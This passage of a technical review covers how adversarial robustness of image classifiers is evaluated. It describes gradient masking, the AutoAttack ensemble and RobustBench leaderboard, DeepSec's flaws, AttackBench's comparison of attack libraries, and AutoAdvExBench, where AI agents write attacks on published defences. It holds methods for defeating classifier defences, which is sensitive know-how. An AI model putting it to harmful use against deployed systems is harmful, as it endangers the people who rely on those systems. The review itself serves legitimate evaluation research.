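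- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** occur when the defence passes the image through a long loop of calculations, so that the gradient becomes enormous or shrinks to almost nothing. The attacker can search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and so avoid computing a gradient through it.

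Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one; an attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with access; random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none; raising the budget doesn't make attacks more successful; and an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy down to zero. The list is useful for catching bad evaluations, but a defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.

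### The four attacks in AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and the result depends on the expert. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks intended as a minimum test that anyone could run on any defence without adjusting the attacks.

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It tries to increase cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.
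- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine targets.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack, meaning that it uses only the model's outputs. It tries random changes, guided by the scores, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine targets cover every wrong label. On datasets with more classes, the attacks target the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. The three gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each time. Croce and Hein kept all settings the same for every dataset, norm and model, so authors can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

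The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with one cause of masking. Suppose a network gives "cat" a raw score of 5, "dog" 3 and "ship" 1, and the image shows a cat. If someone multiplies all the network's scores by 1,000, it still makes exactly the same decisions. However, the computed probability of "cat" now rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. In its basic form, the DLR loss is

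DLR = −(score of the true label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the cat picture, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. The loss is positive only when the network gets the image wrong. The targeted version replaces the highest other score with the score of the chosen wrong label and slightly changes the denominator.

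This happens in practice too. One published CIFAR-10 network still classified 79.67% of the images correctly under APGD-CE, but only 41.16% under targeted APGD-DLR. In a separate test on the same network, Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and that simply dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work much better.

### How APGD adjusts its step size

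Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps cover the allowed region quickly but overshoot good points, while small steps may never get far from the starting point. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stops rising after a few rounds, so running PGD for longer doesn't help much.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is enough to take a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. It then checks its progress at fixed points, which come after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. At each check it halves the step size if either of these is true:

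1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss.
2. The last check left the step size alone, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

If 16 of the first 22 steps (73%) increased the loss, APGD halves the step size. If 17 did (77%), it keeps the step size the same unless the best loss has failed to improve. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image it has found. For a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and might fall to 8/255, then 4/255. Each update also carries over part of the previous one, as in the momentum method in CleverHans.

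The checks get closer together later in the run, as the search moves from exploring to refining. If the user allows 1,000 rounds, APGD spreads the checks over all 1,000 and explores for longer. The number of rounds is therefore the only setting to choose, and AutoAttack fixes that too.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the models on which it lost had masked gradients, and on these an extreme fixed step of 2ε happened to work best. Other libraries contain their own versions of APGD, and AttackBench measures how much these differ.

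### Counting the worst result for each image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In the invented example below, the model classifies all ten images correctly before any attack.

| Attack | Images it can fool | Correct after this attack alone | Correct after running the attacks in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 5 |
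| Targeted FAB | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Square Attack | 5, 6, 10 | 7 | 4 |

The model classifies only images 1 to 4 correctly under all four attacks, so its robust accuracy is 40%. Averaging its accuracy over the four attacks would give 60%, and using only the strongest attack would give 50%. Square Attack is the weakest of the four, but it's the only one that succeeds on image 10. To save time, AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images where the earlier attacks failed, so here Square Attack would run on five images instead of ten.

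*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, that Carlini criticised for reporting averages over attacks. An average is the wrong measure because an attacker needs only one method that works.

A real model's accuracy can vary far more between attacks than this. In Croce and Hein's study, one defended CIFAR-10 network classified 89.48% of images correctly under APGD-CE and none under targeted APGD-DLR.

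### How far the published scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models from recent papers, excluding defences with a random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and one MNIST model from 64.25% to zero. For the other model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original paper's figure, which was obtained using PGD with 180 restarts.

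Some of the original figures came from a subset of the test images, so small differences don't mean much. Many models lost only a few points. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost three and ended at 44.04%, which put it ahead of several newer defences whose reported scores had been much higher. Croce and Hein also tested nine configurations of randomised defences, using a modified AutoAttack that averages over repeated runs. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

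The result is still an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, but for a few models we know how close it is. The leaderboard includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a mathematical proof that at least 32.24% of its answers can't change within the budget. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the limit is at most 0.4 points too high. But this network was trained specifically to make such proofs possible, and it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, so we can't infer from it how close the limit is for the large networks at the top of the ranking.

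AutoAttack did much worse on k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences Tramèr examined. Each layer of this network keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the predictions change erratically and the gradient is useless. The original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, mostly through Square Attack, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

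### Rules of the leaderboard

RobustBench has separate tables for different threat models, which define the changes an attacker may make. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ₂ table with a budget of 0.5. Other tables cover common corruptions such as fog and blur. These involve no attacker, so the score is the average accuracy on the corrupted images.

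The maintainers exclude three kinds of model from the ranking, which closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients:

- Models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their inputs. Attacks without gradients are weaker, and BPDA needs fitting to each defence.
- Models with a random component. Averaging over runs doesn't always work, and since such a model can give two answers to the same image, even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
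- Models that run an optimisation loop before answering, because computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues say such defences often stop the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. They admit the exclusions may bias the ranking, since randomness can improve robustness, and promise to relax them once a reliable standard test exists. RobustBench accepts models with proofs of robustness if they satisfy the same rules.

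To enter a model in the ranking, authors must have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Authors may temporarily submit their own AutoAttack result without the model, but the maintainers label it unverified and may later remove it. The table also shows which models used extra training data, because extra data raises both clean and robust accuracy.

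Each row has two robust accuracies, one from AutoAttack and one labelled "best known". Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can submit the result, and the lower figure goes in the "best known" column. After the k-winners-take-all case, the maintainers added an automatic warning, which appears if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it should lower the accuracy very little at that stage if the gradients are sound. The ten-image model above would trigger the warning, because Square Attack takes it from 50% to 40%.

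The project also offers the Model Zoo, a library from which users can download a defended model with two lines of code. It held more than 80 models when the paper came out. Researchers can use them to test new attacks, which they had mostly tried on the same two or three well-known networks. The best and second-best attacks on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points, too little to show much about which is better in general.

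### The rankings in 2026

The CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench listed 98 defended models in April 2026. The top model was a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The package documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues lists networks by Wang and colleagues (2023) first in the CIFAR-10 ℓ₂ and CIFAR-100 tables, and a network by Xu and colleagues first in the ImageNet table.

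| Table | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | Wang | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wang | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Xu | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 score is almost 30 points higher than the 44.04% that Mądry's network scored, but the leading network still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

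The maintainers last changed the code on 31 March 2025 and released the current package on 11 April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. SourcePulse's *robustbench by RobustBench* showed no newer change in February 2026. No model in the CIFAR-10 table is dated later than 2024, so the ranking probably misses some recent progress.

### Can a defence overfit to AutoAttack?

If everyone knows which four attacks count, researchers will tend to keep the ideas that withstand those four, even unintentionally. The leaderboard has some good evidence of this. In four cases, researchers added a component to a network that was already listed. Three of these additions use MeanSparse, which filters the network's internal signals, and one uses a neural ODE block, a layer based on differential equations. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table.

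| Original network | Original, best known | Added component | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Rebuffi, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Wang, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

With AutoAttack alone, all four additions look like improvements of one to five points, and MeanSparse would be first on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks removed the whole gain each time. The attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA, while for the neural ODE network it was enough to add adversarial examples made on the original network. There's no sign that the modified networks are better than the originals, though they may not be worse either, since the originals haven't necessarily faced equally determined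 attacks. The automatic warning is on for the neural ODE network but off for the MeanSparse ones, so it doesn't catch every case.

The RobustBench maintainers see AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. On the project's website, they argue that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardised, whereas a standard test is accurate for most models as long as the ranking excludes models that are hard to evaluate this way. They invite outsiders to submit better attacks, and Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning does consistently better with a similar amount of computation.

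That is a reasonable division of labour, but it depends on people writing the adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues criticise an older site, RobustML, for relying on outside evaluations that didn't arrive often enough, and their own ranking has a milder form of the same problem. Only 16 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score, and for 11 of those the difference is under 0.2 points. For the other 82, the table doesn't show whether stronger attacks failed or nobody tried one. Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and AutoAdvExBench tests this claim with AI agents. A gain of a point or two on AutoAttack is weak evidence that a new defence works until someone has seriously attacked it by hand.

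### Small changes to small pictures

Another objection is that real attacks and accidents aren't limited to changes within an ℓ∞ budget. Someone might rotate a picture, put a sticker on a road sign or photograph one in fog. Croce and colleagues agree that resisting small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a high rank doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They defend the measure partly because models trained for it have proved useful in other ways, such as a starting point for learning new tasks.

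In an example from RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary network correctly classifies 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training does help on average across all the types of corruption. Still, anyone choosing a model for a camera that works in fog would do better to look at the fog results than at the main ranking.

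CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, at 32 by 32 pixels. The maintainers have added CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tables, which largely addresses this complaint, although the CIFAR-10 table has far more entries. CIFAR-10 results don't carry over well to the other datasets. The best robust accuracy is 73.71% on CIFAR-10 but 42.66% on CIFAR-100, with the same budget and image size. Peng's design ranks fourth on CIFAR-10 but seventeenth on ImageNet, where large transformer networks take many of the higher places.

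*VanillaBench* (2026), which describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, raises a different complaint, that it has no ordinary models for comparison. This is slightly overstated, because the CIFAR-10 table includes one undefended network, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. That network is much smaller than Bartoldson's, and an undefended network of Bartoldson's size might well do better than 94.78%. The 1.1-point gap in clean accuracy between the two listed networks therefore probably understates how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

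## AttackBench: testing the attacks themselves

AttackBench ranks attack programs by how small a change each one needs to fool a fixed set of nine image classifiers, whereas RobustBench ranks models against a fixed set of attacks. Each library's version of an attack is a separate entry, so the results also show whether two libraries' versions perform equally well.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers who invent new attacks usually show them beating older ones, but use different models, code and amounts of computation each time. This also matters for testing defences, because a weak attack program makes any model look robust. The same problem had come up in 2019 with a platform called DeepSec.

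### DeepSec, an earlier warning

Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a uniform system for comparing attacks and defences, at a leading security conference. They wrote their own versions of 16 attacks, tested them on 13 defended models, and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, checked four of the attacks and one defence, and found at least one serious flaw in each. He presented the critique as a poster at the same conference.

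| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's own code) |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% (CleverHans) |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100% (earlier research) |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% (earlier research) |

The FGSM comparison is the clearest because Carlini ran his code on DeepSec's own MNIST model with the same budget, whereas the earlier research may have used other networks. CleverHans already had correct versions of all the code he checked, but Ling and colleagues had not compared their code with it.

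DeepSec also generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them, so the attacks never used a defended model's gradients. In a GitHub discussion, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compared this to designing a computer that stores its bytes in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it until somebody rewrote the malware.

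The DeepSec team replied that they had deliberately studied attackers who don't know about the defence. They added that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, and nobody can prove that a given one is the best. That is true, but they could have run their standard attacks, unchanged, directly on the defended models, as RobustBench does. Carlini said the design was acceptable as a study of whether adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, provided the team said so wherever they drew conclusions. By then, a speaker at another conference had quoted DeepSec as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

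Some of the comparisons between attacks were wrong too. DeepSec reported that a one-step attack succeeded 39% of the time against an adversarially trained network, while its stronger iterative version succeeded 16.3% of the time. The first figure was a percentage of the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, and the second was a percentage of all 1,000 images. The one-step attack therefore fooled the network on about 52 images, and the iterative attack on 163.

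The results had no error bars either. Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so differences of several points between attacks could easily be due to chance. In another table, attacks on MNIST succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Any change allowed by a smaller budget is also allowed by a larger one, so a good attack can't do worse with a larger one.

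### Models, programs and the limit on computation

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations. Cinà and colleagues took them from six libraries (CleverHans, Foolbox, ART, TorchAttacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib) and from the original authors' code where they could get it. They count a program once for each norm it supports, which gives 6 entries for ℓ₀ (the number of values changed), 21 for ℓ₁ (the sum of the sizes of the changes), 42 for ℓ₂ and 33 for ℓ∞. They ran all 102 on CIFAR-10 and 35 of them on ImageNet. They report 815 experiments in total, but the numbers of implementations and models imply 650.

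The five CIFAR-10 models are:

- an undefended network;
- a network with a certified defence, meaning one that comes with proofs of robustness;
- a network with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which is meant to help against unfamiliar attacks;
- the k-winners-take-all network that had caused AutoAttack trouble;
- an adversarially trained network by Wang and colleagues, whose models lead two of RobustBench's tables.

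The four ImageNet models are an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. The attacks ran on the full CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

Each program may use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes together. A forward pass runs the image through the network to get its scores, and a backward pass computes the gradient. A step of PGD needs one of each, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. Limiting the number of steps would be less fair, since some attacks use extra passes to restart several times or tune their settings.

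AttackBench counts the passes by putting each model inside a wrapper, a layer of code between the attack and the model. After 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running without an error but makes no more progress. With the wrapper, Cinà and colleagues didn't have to edit anyone's attack code and risk introducing new bugs.

The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far. Some programs return the last image they tried, even if an earlier one was closer to the original, and AttackBench scores them on the earlier one. Someone who runs the same program without the wrapper gets the worse image, so the score overstates how well these programs perform on their own.

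AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks such as PGD with several budgets and finds the smallest that succeeds, so that it can compare them with attacks that look for the smallest change, such as Carlini-Wagner. Under ℓ∞ it starts at 1/255. If the attack fails there, it tries 2/255 and then 4/255. If 4/255 works, it tries 3/255, and so on for ten attempts. All ten share the 2,000 passes, which leaves PGD about 100 steps for each.

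The programs otherwise run with their default settings, except for Carlini-Wagner. Most versions of that attack run for 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run to find the constant c, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the search to fit the limit.

### Security evaluation curves and optimality

A success rate at one budget can be misleading, because one attack may be better at 2/255 and another at 8/255. AttackBench therefore uses the security evaluation curve, which plots a model's robust accuracy against the budget. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when the budget is zero and falls as the budget grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner, so the area under the curve is smaller. Cinà, Rony and colleagues call it a robustness evaluation curve in the version of their paper published in 2025.

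The area also depends on the model, since an accurate and robust model leaves a large area under the curve of any attack. To correct for this, Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with an imaginary best attack, a*, which uses the smallest change that any attack found for each image. They measure the area up to ε₀, the smallest budget at which a* reduces the model's accuracy to zero.

Let ρ be the clean accuracy and A(a) the area under the curve of attack a between 0 and ε₀. The local optimality of the attack on that model is

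local optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A(a)) / (ρ · ε₀ − A(a*)).

This formula uses ρ where the printed one has ρ(ε₀), because Cinà and colleagues describe the quantity as the clean accuracy. An attack that never succeeds leaves an area of ρ · ε₀ and scores 0, and one that matches a* on every image scores 1.

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 0.9 and ε₀ is 8 units. A useless attack leaves an area of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the best combined attack leaves 3.2 and the attack under test leaves 4.8, the local optimality is

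(7.2 − 4.8) / (7.2 − 3.2) = 2.4 / 4.0 = 0.6.

Dividing each area by the clean accuracy gives the average change an attack needs to fool the model on images it normally gets right. This is 3.2/0.9, or about 3.6 units, for the best combined attack. For the attack under test it is about 5.3 units, counting any image on which that attack fails within the range as 8.

AttackBench ranks attacks separately for each norm by global optimality, which is an attack's local optimality averaged over all the models for a dataset. When somebody adds a new attack, the maintainers recalculate the scores from the stored distances and don't have to rerun the old attacks.

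A weakness of the score is that ε₀ depends on the one image that needs the largest change. Suppose one image out of 10,000 in the example needed a change of 16 units, while both attacks fooled the model on all the others within 8. The two areas would hardly change, but the area for a useless attack would double to 14.4, and the score would rise from 0.6 to about 0.86. The order of attacks on one model stays the same, but the gaps between their scores shrink, which also affects how much that model contributes to the global ranking.

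### Which attacks did best

Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the original targeted and untargeted versions of APGD score 97.6% and 97.5%, followed by Foolbox's basic iterative method at 94.6%. Under ℓ₂, APGD ties for first with DDN, an attack that adjusts the direction and size of the change separately. These results support RobustBench's choice of APGD for two of its four attacks. No attack reaches 100%, so even the best misses smaller changes that some other program finds. Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks, as AutoAttack does.

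None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking ones rescale the gradient so that the gradient's length doesn't determine how far the image moves. Some of the best attacks are slow. Under ℓ₁ on ImageNet, APGD scores 98%, while PDPGD, another gradient attack, scores 97.3% in about a third of the time.

### The same attack in different libraries

The most striking difference is in APGD under ℓ₁ on CIFAR-10, where the original code scores 90.9% and ART's version scores about 26%. On the network by Wang and colleagues, the original scores 97% and ART's version scores 3%.

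Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starting points. ART uses five by default, where the original uses one. The extra starts use up passes at one budget, so the program reaches the limit before it can try smaller budgets. There may be other causes, because the original entry is APGD-ℓ₁, a variant designed for this norm, while the results list ART's version as APGD. Either way, ART's default isn't a bug, since someone testing a model at a single budget with no limit on passes might well want five starts. The 26% describes ART's default settings in this test.

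On ImageNet, the original APGD scores only 36.2% under ℓ₂ and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scores 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. That may explain part of the gap, but the original is among the best programs on CIFAR-10, so the cross-entropy loss alone doesn't always lead to poor results. The original's ℓ₂ score is also uncertain, because the table of top attacks groups the two versions together as giving similar results.

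Other differences affect how quickly a program uses up its passes. Some versions of Carlini-Wagner and FAB compute the gradients of two scores separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the scores first would give the same answer with one. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, ART's Carlini-Wagner attack used about 1,500 backward passes and 475 forward passes, while Foolbox's used 780 of each.

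### Where CleverHans ranks

CleverHans has only three of AttackBench's 102 entries: FGSM under ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, and Carlini-Wagner under ℓ₂. AttackBench doesn't include the CleverHans version of PGD. Both FGSM entries are among the five worst attacks for their norm on CIFAR-10, at about 38% and 63%, because FGSM is a weak attack, not because the code is bad. FGSM takes a single step, which leaves little room for coding errors, and the five libraries that implement it under ℓ∞ all get the same score on every model.

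The Carlini-Wagner attack is a better test of the code. The table shows the percent local optimality of each library's version under ℓ₂. The averages are calculated from the five scores.

| Library | Undefended | Certified | Confidence-calibrated | k-winners-take-all | Wang | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
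| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

CleverHans comes third, almost level with Foolbox. It has the best score of the five on two networks, by a wide margin on the confidence-calibrated one, and the worst on the certified network. A researcher who tested only one network could therefore conclude that CleverHans has the best version or the worst, depending on the network.

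### Coding errors

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three of them, all of which cause crashes. The original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes if any image in the starting batch is still correctly classified. TorchAttacks' DeepFool can look up a label that doesn't exist, and Foolbox's ℓ₀ version of the FMN attack can look up a position that doesn't exist in the image.

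An attack that runs normally but finds poor adversarial examples does more harm than one that crashes, because the user may not notice the failure. Cinà and colleagues don't list the best example in their results among the errors. When TorchAttacks' APGD processes one image at a time, it shares first place under ℓ∞, at about 98.5%. With batches of 128 images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never began its search. Its reported success rate on the undefended network was then 5.2%, which is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The fault may lie in the library or in the way it interacts with the wrapper.

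By definition, an attack like this should score 0, but the appendix lists scores of 66% on the undefended network and between 56% and 64% on the other four under ℓ∞. Other programs that usually failed also have high scores. DeepRobust's ℓ₂ version of PGD, for example, had a success rate of 9.5% on Wang's network but a score of 67.6%. Something in the calculation must differ from the published formula. The top of the ranking is probably reliable, because those programs succeeded on nearly every image, but the scores of programs with low success rates aren't. Some of these programs are in the Carlini-Wagner table. On the k-winners-take-all network, ART's version succeeded on only 36.9% of images and TorchAttacks' on 51.4%.

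### How far to trust the ranking

Nobody knows the smallest change that would fool each model on each image, so AttackBench compares each attack with the best combined results of the programs that Cinà and colleagues tried. If all of them miss a small change, the benchmark misses it too, and a high score means only that an attack did about as well as the others combined. This matters especially for the k-winners-take-all network. Square Attack caused most of the drop in that network's accuracy, but AttackBench leaves it out because it tests only gradient-based attacks.

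With only five models, the choice of models also matters a lot. Under ℓ∞, the original FAB scores more than 95% on four of the CIFAR-10 networks but 0.8% on k-winners-take-all, which brings its average down to about 78%. That average greatly understates how well FAB works on an ordinary adversarially trained model.

The limit on passes and the default settings favour some programs over others. A default that suits a long run may waste passes in a short one, as ART's five starts do. Cinà and colleagues justify the limit partly by citing four earlier papers that used 1,000 steps, three of which came from members of their own team. Two team members, Rony and Ben Ayed, also wrote AdvLib, which ranks very well, and members of the team invented DDN and the winning ℓ₀ attack. This doesn't mean the results are biased, and a team of experts might be expected to write good attacks. Outsiders can check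 the results because the benchmark code is public, and *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, repackages it as a library that is easier to use.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, apply the same results to certification. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, and they warn that a certificate could be worthless if the test behind it used a weak attack. They advise people to check attack code carefully before relying on it. The warning is reasonable, though the paper adds no new experiments. It also attributes APGD's 90.9% score to AdvLib's version, but the scores for individual models in the original paper's appendix average about 91% for the original code and about 81% for AdvLib's.

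The AttackBench website goes further, suggesting that flawed attack programs may have inflated published results and that the field could need a complete re-evaluation. Some papers' results may be inflated, but AttackBench tested the programs on nine models and didn't re-examine the papers that had used them.

### BlackboxBench and attacks without the model's gradients

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 59 black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Of these, 29 query the target model repeatedly, using either its probabilities (score-based attacks) or only its final label (decision-based attacks). The other 30 are transfer attacks, which use the gradients of a substitute model and rely on the resulting images fooling the target too.

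Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on one model under one set of conditions, and published a leaderboard. They score query attacks partly by the number of queries needed, because a real service may charge for queries or block a user who sends too many. Score-based attacks needed fewer queries and smaller changes when they also used a substitute model. Adversarial examples transferred better between models trained in the same way. A defended model may therefore look safer than it is if the tester makes the adversarial examples on an undefended one, as DeepSec did.

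Transfer attacks can also combine several substitute models. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) is a separate benchmark for such attacks, and several of its team members also worked on AttackBench.

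## AutoAdvExBench: real defences that an AI agent must break

AutoAdvExBench is a set of 75 defended image classifiers for testing AI agents, which are language models that can run code, read the output and decide what to try next. The agent must write an attack that defeats each defence. RobustBench relies on volunteers to write adaptive attacks, a task that Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate. Tramèr and Carlini later helped build AutoAdvExBench, which tests how much of that task an agent can do.

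### The task and the score

For each defence, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the paper describing the defence, its source code, a function that runs the defended model correctly, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. The agent must return altered versions of all 1,000 images without exceeding the budget. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. The agent may use any method and any amount of computation, though the team asks people to report what their agents cost to run.

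The benchmark then runs the defended model on the returned images and compares the model's answers with the original labels, so no human has to judge the attack or the agent's explanation. Security problems involving language models are often harder to score. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that these problems are less clearly defined than small changes to images.

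A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. One model in the set classifies 85.3% of clean images correctly, so its threshold is about 42.7%. The best attack lowered its accuracy to 48.3%, so the defence doesn't count as broken, even though the attack fooled the model on more than a third of the images. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer to plot the robust accuracies of all the defences in sorted order, and suggest reporting the average as well. An agent that returned the images unchanged would leave the average accuracy at 85.8%.

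### From 612,495 papers to 51 implementations

The team wanted defences that researchers had actually published, with code that nobody had tidied up for a test.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Collect nearly all arXiv papers from ten years | 612,495 |
| Keep those on adversarial machine learning, using a simple statistical filter | just over 10,000 |
| Keep possible defences, as judged by the language model GPT-4o | 1,652 |
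| Confirm by hand that each is a defence with public code, and drop near-duplicates | 211 |
| Get the code to run | 46 |

The near-duplicates were mostly variants of adversarial training, which differ in how they train the model but look much the same to an attacker. The 46 papers correspond to 40 code repositories and 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have a second version by other researchers. The published list includes two papers twice, so there appear to be 44 different papers.

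The last step removed 165 of the 211 papers, or 78%, after a few hours of work on each. Most were removed because the code needed outdated libraries, such as version 0.11 of TensorFlow, or came without instructions for installing it or training the model. Carlini and colleagues stress that these papers aren't necessarily wrong, and that in many cases they couldn't recreate the right software set-up.

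Published code is therefore far from being a usable test subject, a problem that also affects collections of real bugs. The losses may also bias the benchmark, because a defence was more likely to be kept if it was well documented or used libraries that still install. Some researchers helped the team get their own defences working, but a builder of test subjects can't always count on such help.

The other 24 defences come from a self-study course on evaluating robustness that Carlini and Kurakin wrote at Google in 2020. These are real defences from the literature, rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible. The team compares them to "capture the flag" puzzles, which security professionals solve for practice. The 24 defences probably use only about a dozen different models, since 22 of them form pairs with identical clean accuracy.

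### Results from 2025

The first results, from March 2025, are now out of date. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Its successor, Sonnet 3.7, broke 21% of the real defences, the best result, but only 54% of the exercises. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer results in the paper's July version.

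| Agent | Teaching exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The March paper gives inconsistent counts for Sonnet 3.5 on real code, six of 51 in one place and nine in another, but the July version keeps the 13% figure.

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Testing them only on the exercises would have missed most of the difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a similar problem with two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the security benchmarks first used to compare them, although Mythos was much better at developing exploits.

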